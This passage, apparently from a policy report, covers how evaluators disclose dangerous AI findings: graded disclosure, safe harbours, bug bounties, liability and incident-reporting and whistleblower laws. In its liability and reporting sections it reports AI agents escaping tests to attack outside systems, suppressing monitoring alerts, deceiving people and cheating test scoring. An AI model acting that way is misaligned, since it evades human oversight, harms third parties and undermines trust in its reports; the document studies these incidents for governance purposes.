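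The 12-to-6 vote is also a reason not to rely on one specialist. Eighteen board members had the same paper and plenty of expert advice, but still disagreed about whether the paper would help someone do harm. If two specialists disagree about the biology pages, the evaluator should tell the developer about the disagreement and keep the details private while it gets a third opinion.

### Sharing different amounts with different people

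The choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing is usually a false one. Under graded disclosure, the public learns that a danger exists, while the details go only to people who can check it or reduce it. For the biology pages, it could work like this:

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety contact | The pages, the prompt, the settings and what the evaluator has checked | Immediately |
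| One or two approved specialists | The passages they need for a judgement | As soon as the evaluator has ruled out obvious faults |
| Other developers whose models may share the ability | What to test for, without the prompt or the pages | Once a specialist thinks the danger is real, or earlier if a release is close |
| Officials or companies that can prepare defences | The type of threat and the technical details they need to counter it | Once a specialist thinks the danger is real |
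| The public | The model, the broad field, the seriousness of the finding and what the developer did | At an agreed date, normally no later than release |

Project Zero's early announcements are a useful precedent for the last row. The team argues that attackers gain little from hearing that a product has an unspecified flaw, because all complex software has flaws. A malicious person would learn more from a notice that a particular model can help with biological weapons, because they would then know which model to try. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep the public description broad and, for an unreleased model, to wait until the developer has had a chance to respond. Naming the field would normally add little risk, since developers already publish their own judgements about whether a model is dangerous in biology.

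But a very vague notice can be useless. "We found a safety issue" could mean a dangerous biological capability or a model that exaggerates its test scores. The evaluator should at least state the severity, the field and whether a specialist has confirmed the finding.

### Can secrecy protect the public without protecting the developer?

Outsiders often cannot tell whether secrecy is meant to protect the public or the company, as with Anthropic's redactions in November. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Google's researchers saw slow fixes when vendors set the timetable, which supports this scepticism.

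Security researchers pressure vendors by threatening to publish the details of a flaw. Project Zero argues that publishing them rarely helps attackers much, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and effort. But the biology pages might be usable as they stand. An evaluator who threatened to publish them would be threatening the public, and the developer would probably not believe the threat.

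The deadline should therefore apply to disclosing that the finding exists and how the developer responded. If the developer has done nothing by the agreed date, the evaluator would publish that it reported a danger and the developer did not act, but keep the dangerous details private. The prospect of embarrassment and questions from customers would still give the developer a reason to act.

Google Project Zero's public list shows how this can work even within one company, because anyone can see when Google is late to fix its own products. On 3 November 2026, the list showed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's Android and Pixel products, and the team had reported two of those as early as 17 March.

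The developer should also not be the only judge of what to withhold. For each omission, the evaluator could record whether the reason is public danger or a trade secret, and set a date to review the decision. The agreed specialists could read the full version and state publicly whether they think the secrecy is justified. If they disagree with each other, they should disclose that, as the biosecurity board did with its vote.

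Readers would still have to trust the specialists. The evaluator could also be wrong about the danger, and a public notice about an unconfirmed finding could unfairly damage a company. The notice should therefore describe the uncertainty and include the developer's reply, as CERT/CC includes vendors' statements.

If the pages worried a specialist and the developer launched the model anyway, the nonprofit might publish something like this: "While testing this model's programming skills, we found what may be a serious danger in biology. One specialist shares our concern. We told the developer a week before release, and it has not told us what it did." That statement would give a malicious reader very little useful information. But under the contract terms that OpenAI has published, the nonprofit would need the developer's permission first.

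## Legal protection for evaluators who go beyond the agreed scope

An evaluator who publishes without permission may be sued for breach of contract, and testing without permission may also be a crime, because most countries ban unauthorized access to computers. Security researchers have faced this threat for decades, and many companies now promise in advance not to sue them. AI evaluators can benefit from these promises, though most cover less than evaluators might hope.

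### What a safe harbour promises

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for useful reports. Anthropic runs one through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its staff can reproduce it. It doesn't pay for physical break-ins, attacks that overload a service, or tricks played on employees.

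A scope list defines what a company will pay researchers for and usually also what it permits them to test. Someone who attacks an unlisted system may not be paid and may lose the legal protection the company offers.

This legal protection is called a safe harbour, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes as a company's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. Researchers act in good faith if they test solely to find or fix a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make the systems safer. GitHub also promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police, and gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies.

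The exemption matters because a company can punish a researcher without going to court. If it closes the researcher's account, the researcher can't finish the work or check whether a fix worked. A promise not to sue doesn't protect the researcher from this unless the company also promises to keep the account open.

A company can only authorise access to its own systems and give up its own claims. If a test damages a supplier's server, the supplier can still sue. Some companies promise to confirm that the researcher followed their rules, which may help in court but does not prevent a lawsuit. GitHub goes further by requiring an affected third party to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher before GitHub can share details of the report with them.

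GitHub's rule works well for a flaw that nobody has exploited. It would be a bad rule for an AI evaluator whose model had already broken into a hospital, because the hospital would have to give up its right to sue before learning what had happened.

Companies also differ on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne recommends that a company should not decide this alone or be able to withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's public bounty leaves the decision to the company's "sole determination". Researchers therefore depend on Anthropic's goodwill in disputes over good faith, when they would most need protection.

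### How far Wesley Wineberg went

A 2015 dispute shows how a researcher and a company can read the same rules differently. Wesley Wineberg, a contractor for the security firm Synack, was looking for flaws in Instagram in his own time. Facebook, which owned Instagram, ran a bug bounty. The dates below come from Threatpost, a security news site.

Following a tip from another researcher, Wineberg found a way to run his own code on an Instagram server. He reported it on 21 October. The next day he reported that he had also reached 60 employee accounts on the server and cracked 12 of their passwords. Facebook put the server behind a firewall. On 28 October it told him that the report on weak passwords was outside the bounty's scope. According to Wineberg, it didn't explain why. Facebook paid him $2,500 for the first report.

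Wineberg had also found a key to Instagram's storage on Amazon's cloud service. The key opened only one of 82 storage areas, but that one contained a second key, which opened all of them. He downloaded several, which held source code and enough secret keys to impersonate Instagram or any of its users.

Wineberg reported this on 1 December. That day Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, called the head of Synack. Stamos said he wanted to keep both sides' lawyers out of the matter, and later denied threatening legal action. Wineberg took the call as a threat of criminal charges, made to a company that could have stopped employing him.

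Facebook argued that Wineberg had gone much further than he needed to. Stamos accepted that Wineberg's conduct had been ethical up to the offer of the $2,500, but objected that downloading data did not help Facebook fix the original flaw. Facebook also accused Wineberg of withholding information about what he had found. Stamos argued that if Facebook accepted such conduct as research, people who wanted to violate users' privacy could use the same excuse.

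Wineberg replied that Facebook's policy did not specifically forbid what he had done. Sophos' *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found Instagram's million dollar bug* (2015) reports that he contrasted it with Microsoft's rules, which explicitly told researchers to stop once they had proved that a flaw existed. According to SecurityWeek, he also said he had asked Facebook whether he should try to go further into its network, and that it had closed off the server without answering.

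Wineberg also said Facebook wanted him to keep all his findings private, but Facebook said it had only asked him not to reveal the non-public information he had taken.

Facebook had the better argument about the downloads. Wineberg could have reported that the second key worked without downloading the contents. But his discovery was valuable, because it showed that an attacker could use one neglected server to reach almost all of Instagram's secrets. Facebook's rules were also vague enough that Stamos promised to look at making them clearer, and calling the head of Synack was a heavy-handed way to settle what they meant.

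This argument would be weaker under Anthropic's current terms. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not keep any data and must report any they come across by accident.

AI evaluators could use a similar rule. If the nonprofit's programmers asked the model to expand the biology pages, that would be like downloading the storage areas, and it would weaken their claim that they stayed within their permission. If they ask the developer whether they may continue and get no answer, they should not treat silence as consent.

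### What the law allows without a promise

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act. People exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from a part of the computer that is off limits to them, and their motive is irrelevant.

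This helps a contracted evaluator. The nonprofit has permission to use the model, so asking it a biology question during a test of software skills might breach the agreement but probably wouldn't be a computer crime. Using the same account to enter the developer's internal files would be much riskier. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier, such as a password.

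In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. The department can change this policy, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing.

Copyright law creates a separate problem because it generally forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In October 2024, the Librarian refused to add an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, such as tests for bias. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came largely from AI companies controlling access to their models, rather than from the ban on bypassing locks.

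The Copyright Office had a point, since a copyright exemption would not restore a closed account. But the refusal left it unclear whether someone who gets around a model's filters without permission is breaking copyright law. HackerOne had supported the exemption. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that it has also urged the Justice Department to extend the department's policy to good-faith AI research.

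Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no specific defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister said the government was looking at adding one for people who find and report vulnerabilities. In the European Union, protection varies by country. Since 2023, Belgium has had a legal framework for researchers who report flaws promptly and do no more than is necessary to find them. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in 2025.

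These reforms are mainly for people who look for security flaws. A defence written for them might not cover an evaluator who finds that a model can explain how to make a weapon, because such a model may have no security flaw in the usual sense.

### Promises made for AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. It called for the government to back a safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models (large models that other products build on) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

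In January 2026, HackerOne announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past its safety measures, even if those tests would not count as traditional security research. Companies must opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default. Neither one changes a programme's scope, so a company could promise to protect AI research while listing only its website as a permitted target.

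Developers' own programmes mostly cover security flaws or ways around safeguards. The table shows whether an ordinary customer could claim a reward for reporting pages like the nonprofit's from a model already on sale.

| Programme | What it covers | Would the biology pages qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No, but Anthropic gives an email address for safety problems |
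| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Techniques that get past its filters across a wide range of biological questions | Only if the customer had joined and found such a technique |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Mainly agents that attackers can hijack or that cause harm, leaks of company secrets, and ways to evade account restrictions | Possibly, at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Ways around a model's biology safeguards | Only if the customer had joined and found a way around them |
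| Google's AI bounty, as launched in October 2025 | Mainly attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak data | No, Google wanted reports of harmful content through its products' feedback tools |

None of these programmes mainly rewards people for discovering that a model has a dangerous ability. The biology bounties come closest, but they pay people to defeat safeguards against dangers the developer already knows about. Someone who finds an unexpected ability in another field could earn nothing, even if that finding is more important.

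OpenAI (2026) introduced its safety bounty to accept reports of problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It excludes general jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) but may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A dangerous ability may have no such fix. Reported attacks that hijack an agent must work at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it could exclude attacks that succeed less often and are easy to repeat.

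The programmes for the most dangerous material are also the most secretive. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can earn up to $35,000, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's description of the programme includes no promise not to take legal action against participants. OpenAI also requires a confidentiality agreement for its biology bounty.

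Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a technique that Anthropic has blocked may still work on another company's model. That is also a reason to warn the other company. Anthropic's public bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, although they must wait for written confirmation before revealing a flaw in Anthropic's own systems. The model safety bounty would be better if it also allowed such reports, but only to other developers' safety teams.

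A bounty would not release the nonprofit from its own contract, even if the programmers entered as customers after the launch.

### When the model harms an outsider

Safe harbours protect researchers who choose what to attack, but in the incidents of 2026 the models chose the targets, which belonged to people who had not promised any such protection.

Irregular's tests for Anthropic were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so a victim could argue that either or both were careless. Their contract may determine which company ultimately pays, but the victim could still sue whichever has more money.

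Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish consider in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) whether a developer could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could count as reckless. The Act also lets some victims sue for their losses.

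Two court cases have been cited as precedents. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021, a court considered a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a car, and found that the claim adequately alleged intent.

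The Morris and Porsche cases do not fit especially well. Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update to the car, whereas Anthropic and Irregular meant their models to attack invented targets. Even after proving recklessness about the damage, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

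Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a similar gap in Britain, where the basic offence requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, so a company that carelessly let a dangerous model loose might not have committed it. The law firm adds that the next company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. An evaluator may also find this harder to argue.

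An executive order of June 2026 also directs the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they removed a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. Such a record could help rebut a charge of recklessness, provided the company followed the plan.

A victim also has to prove whose system was responsible. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. The firm asks whether companies' contracts with AI developers and evaluation contractors require those parties to notify them when an incident in a contractor's environment reaches their systems. Such a term would not have helped most of the victims in 2026, because a model can attack a company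 that has no contract with anyone involved in the test.

A chain of companies can also share responsibility. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* describes how OpenAI's agent reached Hugging Face partly through the cloud company Modal Labs. One of Modal's customers had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. The customer was careless but also a victim, and a court might have to decide how much each party contributed.

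A single large legal claim could ruin a small evaluator. Before running a test that might reach the internet, the evaluator should ask the developer to cover claims from outsiders as long as the evaluator follows an agreed containment plan. The developer could reasonably refuse to pay for harm that the evaluator caused by ignoring the plan. If neither will accept the risk of a claim, they have a good reason to run the test without an internet connection.

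### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the state can argue that OpenAI's testing was unfair, or its statements misleading, without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

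California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs over the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

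No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. It also says it has notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

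Sources disagree even about which company alerted the other to the attack. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs over the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. This matters because the state's case depends partly on how badly OpenAI monitored its tests.

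The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money and profits, and pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer instead. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

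Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI names no outside evaluator, but it may affect what developers let evaluators write. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts. Developers' lawyers may conclude that a frank report could be used as evidence in another lawsuit, and press evaluators to leave out unexpected findings. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose. An evaluator negotiating a clause on unexpected findings could point out that a developer that suppresses a warning may later have to explain why in court.

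## Reporting to governments, and protection for those who do

Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a law that made evaluators report serious dangers would solve much of the nonprofit's problem with its contract. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires evaluators to report. They require developers to report, mostly after somebody has been hurt. But a few of the official channels accept reports from anyone, including outside evaluators.

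### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

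- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a cyberattack involving the model), ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.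 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must still report under the Act but is not bound by these deadlines.

Neither document requires outside evaluators to report. The Code commits signatories to telling users and other third parties how to report an incident, either to the company or directly to the authorities. It also gives some independent evaluators a form of safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a released model and publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory's disclosure procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

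That would help an evaluator who found the biology pages after the launch. It does little for the nonprofit, whose model is still unreleased.

The pages are not a serious incident either, because they have not harmed anyone. But the Code treats help with biological weapons as a risk that signatories must assess before putting a model on the European market. They must also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. A credible warning about biology belongs in that report. The developer writes the report, but the nonprofit can ask in writing whether it will mention the pages.

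### California's exception for tests

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

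The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

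A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone has been harmed, and it covers deception only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have to report the tests that elicited it, and might test less.

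Under the exception, oddly, a developer may have to report deceptive behavior only if evaluators were not looking for it. If a model disables its monitoring in a test that Apollo Research designed to see whether it would, the developer need not report it. If the model does the same thing during a test of programming skill, the developer may have to, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. A developer could reply that any test with monitoring is partly a test of whether the model will interfere with it. A mandate written before the test would help settle that argument, as would a preregistered plan of the kind UK AISI uses.

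The other conditions are narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, whereas UK AISI's agent deceived people on GitHub, and the cheating METR found targeted a test's scoring. The deception must also show an increased risk of catastrophe, and a developer has a lot of discretion to decide that it does not.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, called the narrowing a mistake. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

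Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, according to the text of the law from the California Legislature. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, calls for a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and that the reports are exempt from public-records requests. That exemption makes the channel safer for sensitive material than a public complaint.

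The nonprofit's programmers count as members of the public, but they could not explain on the form why the biology pages qualify as a critical safety incident, because a dangerous ability that nobody has used is not one. Reporting could also still breach their contract, since the law permits them to report but does not require it.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, with some key definitions brought into line with California's. Developers will report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead.

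The deadline is 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, describes this as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The period is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it can start late because it depends on the developer's determination. A developer that spends three weeks deciding whether a strange log amounts to an incident might meet New York's deadline and miss California's. The new office could use its rulemaking power to prevent this.

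Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, from January 2027 |
| What counts | Serious harm or disruption, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Injury or catastrophic harm of certain kinds, or deception of the developer outside a test for it | Critical safety incidents, on definitions close to California's |
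| How fast | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| To whom | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Department of Financial Services |
| Must an outside evaluator report? | No | No | No |

Evaluators have no deadlines of their own, but they can affect these. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that has received a dated message describing it will find it hard to argue that it hadn't discovered it. The evaluator should therefore send its warning in writing, describe what the model did, and mention the laws it thinks might apply. It doesn't need to be right about the law, because the developer's lawyers will have to consider the question either way.

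Under California's law, finding a dangerous capability does not start such a deadline. This is the largest gap in these regimes for findings outside an evaluator's mandate, because telling a government about a dangerous capability is most useful before anyone has been hurt.

### Washington's voluntary framework

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents of this kind. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). Developers may give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the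 US National Security Agency (NSA) (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It states that it is not intended to create a licensing or preclearance system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

In practice the government may have more influence than this suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. An evaluator who knew of a danger would have no obvious way to report it through such a system, and could not tell whether the government had already found it.

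The order is mainly about cybersecurity, so an outside evaluator who finds a hacking danger could reasonably ask the developer to raise it during the 30-day window. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, seems a better place to send the biology pages.

Congress could strengthen or weaken reporting to the government. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Findings of dangerous capabilities would then routinely reach the government, whoever first noticed them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53's reporting rules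 without replacing them, the public would lose a reporting channel that has existed for less than a year. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress.

### Would the law protect an evaluator's employee?

Suppose a specialist confirms that the biology pages are dangerous, the developer launches the model anyway, and the nonprofit's director decides to say nothing to avoid losing future work. One of the programmers wants to tell an authority. The nonprofit could dismiss the programmer, and the developer could sue for breach of confidence.

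SB 53's whistleblower protections would not help the programmer, who works for the nonprofit, not the developer. They stop a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR employee embedded in Anthropic's offices would probably not qualify either, nor would an Anthropic engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety. Earlier drafts also included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

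The restriction is hard to justify. Contracted evaluators do much of the work the definition describes, and they may be the only people outside the company who have seen the evidence. Covering them would burden developers little if they, like covered employees under SB 53, could report outside the company only to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is much broader. It covers people working for a company's contractors and subcontractors, and lets them report to a public authority without telling their employer first. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law, and no contract can waive these rights. The Directive also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work, and it lists cancelling a contract for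 services as a form of retaliation. The nonprofit would therefore have some protection if the developer ended its contract because of the programmer's report.

The AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. Since November 2025, the AI Office has had an online tool that people can use to report suspected breaches anonymously. But the programmer would need to suspect a breach, and a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach. A developer that knew about the pages and left them out of its report to the AI Office might well have committed a breach. The programmer would also need the protection of some member state's national law, which would be difficult to get for someone living and working in California.

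The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit the programmer's situation best. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It covers employees and independent contractors, but someone who works for a contractor is not clearly the developer's employee or its contractor. A sentence naming the staff of contracted evaluators would remove the doubt. Like the other bills, it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it.

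One American protection already covers the programmer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employees, contractors and consultants can use it. But it doesn't stop the nonprofit from dismissing the programmer, and its wording does not extend to claims for breach of contract. The official must also be federal, state or local, so the law would not protect a message to the British institute.

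| Law | Does it cover the programmer? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Developer cannot silence covered employees by contract |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, where a member state's law applies | No, but a reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough | Overrides the contract |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Unclear | Yes | Nobody can waive the protection by contract |
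| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes | No | Blocks trade-secret claims only |

The two laws that clearly cover the programmer require a suspected violation, so the programmer should look at what the developer has told the public. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer received the nonprofit's warning and then announced that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the programmer might reasonably suspect a violation. The trade-secret immunity would then apply, and so could California's general whistleblower law, which forbids employers to punish employees for reporting suspected violations to a government agency.

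This is a roundabout way to report a danger to public health, because it depends on the developer having said something false. A company that published nothing about biology would be harder to report than one that published a careless reassurance. The programmer should see a lawyer before doing anything else. If the programmer suspects a violation, the immunity allows them to show the lawyer the pages themselves.

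### What happened when AI companies told Washington first

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to disclose a danger that affected almost everyone who uses the internet. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects online traffic. They were testing the models' cryptographic abilities on purpose, so the finding was within their mandate. They could not fix the problem themselves, and telling everyone at once could have helped attackers.

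The companies told the US government about the weaknesses. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they wrote that they had done so promptly and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The statement does not give the dates when they found the weaknesses. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent.

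The public first heard about the discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

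By then the government was reportedly doing more than receiving the information. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The companies' joint statement mentions restricted access and tighter security but no pause.

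Telling the government early meant the agencies could warn the people who run sensitive networks, and give them steps to take, without publishing an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move to the new encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The public warning was less successful. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms, and that the experts who knew were, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. People relied on partial information instead. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated a source's claim that one widely used method was broken, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories.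 The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Naming the algorithms would have told attackers where to look, but the NSA's guidance had already listed methods to replace, and at least one specialist had used it to guess at what had been discovered. By then, secrecy was confusing ordinary users more than it was hindering skilled attackers. The agencies could have named the affected systems without revealing the method of attack.

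### Careful disclosure without a slowdown

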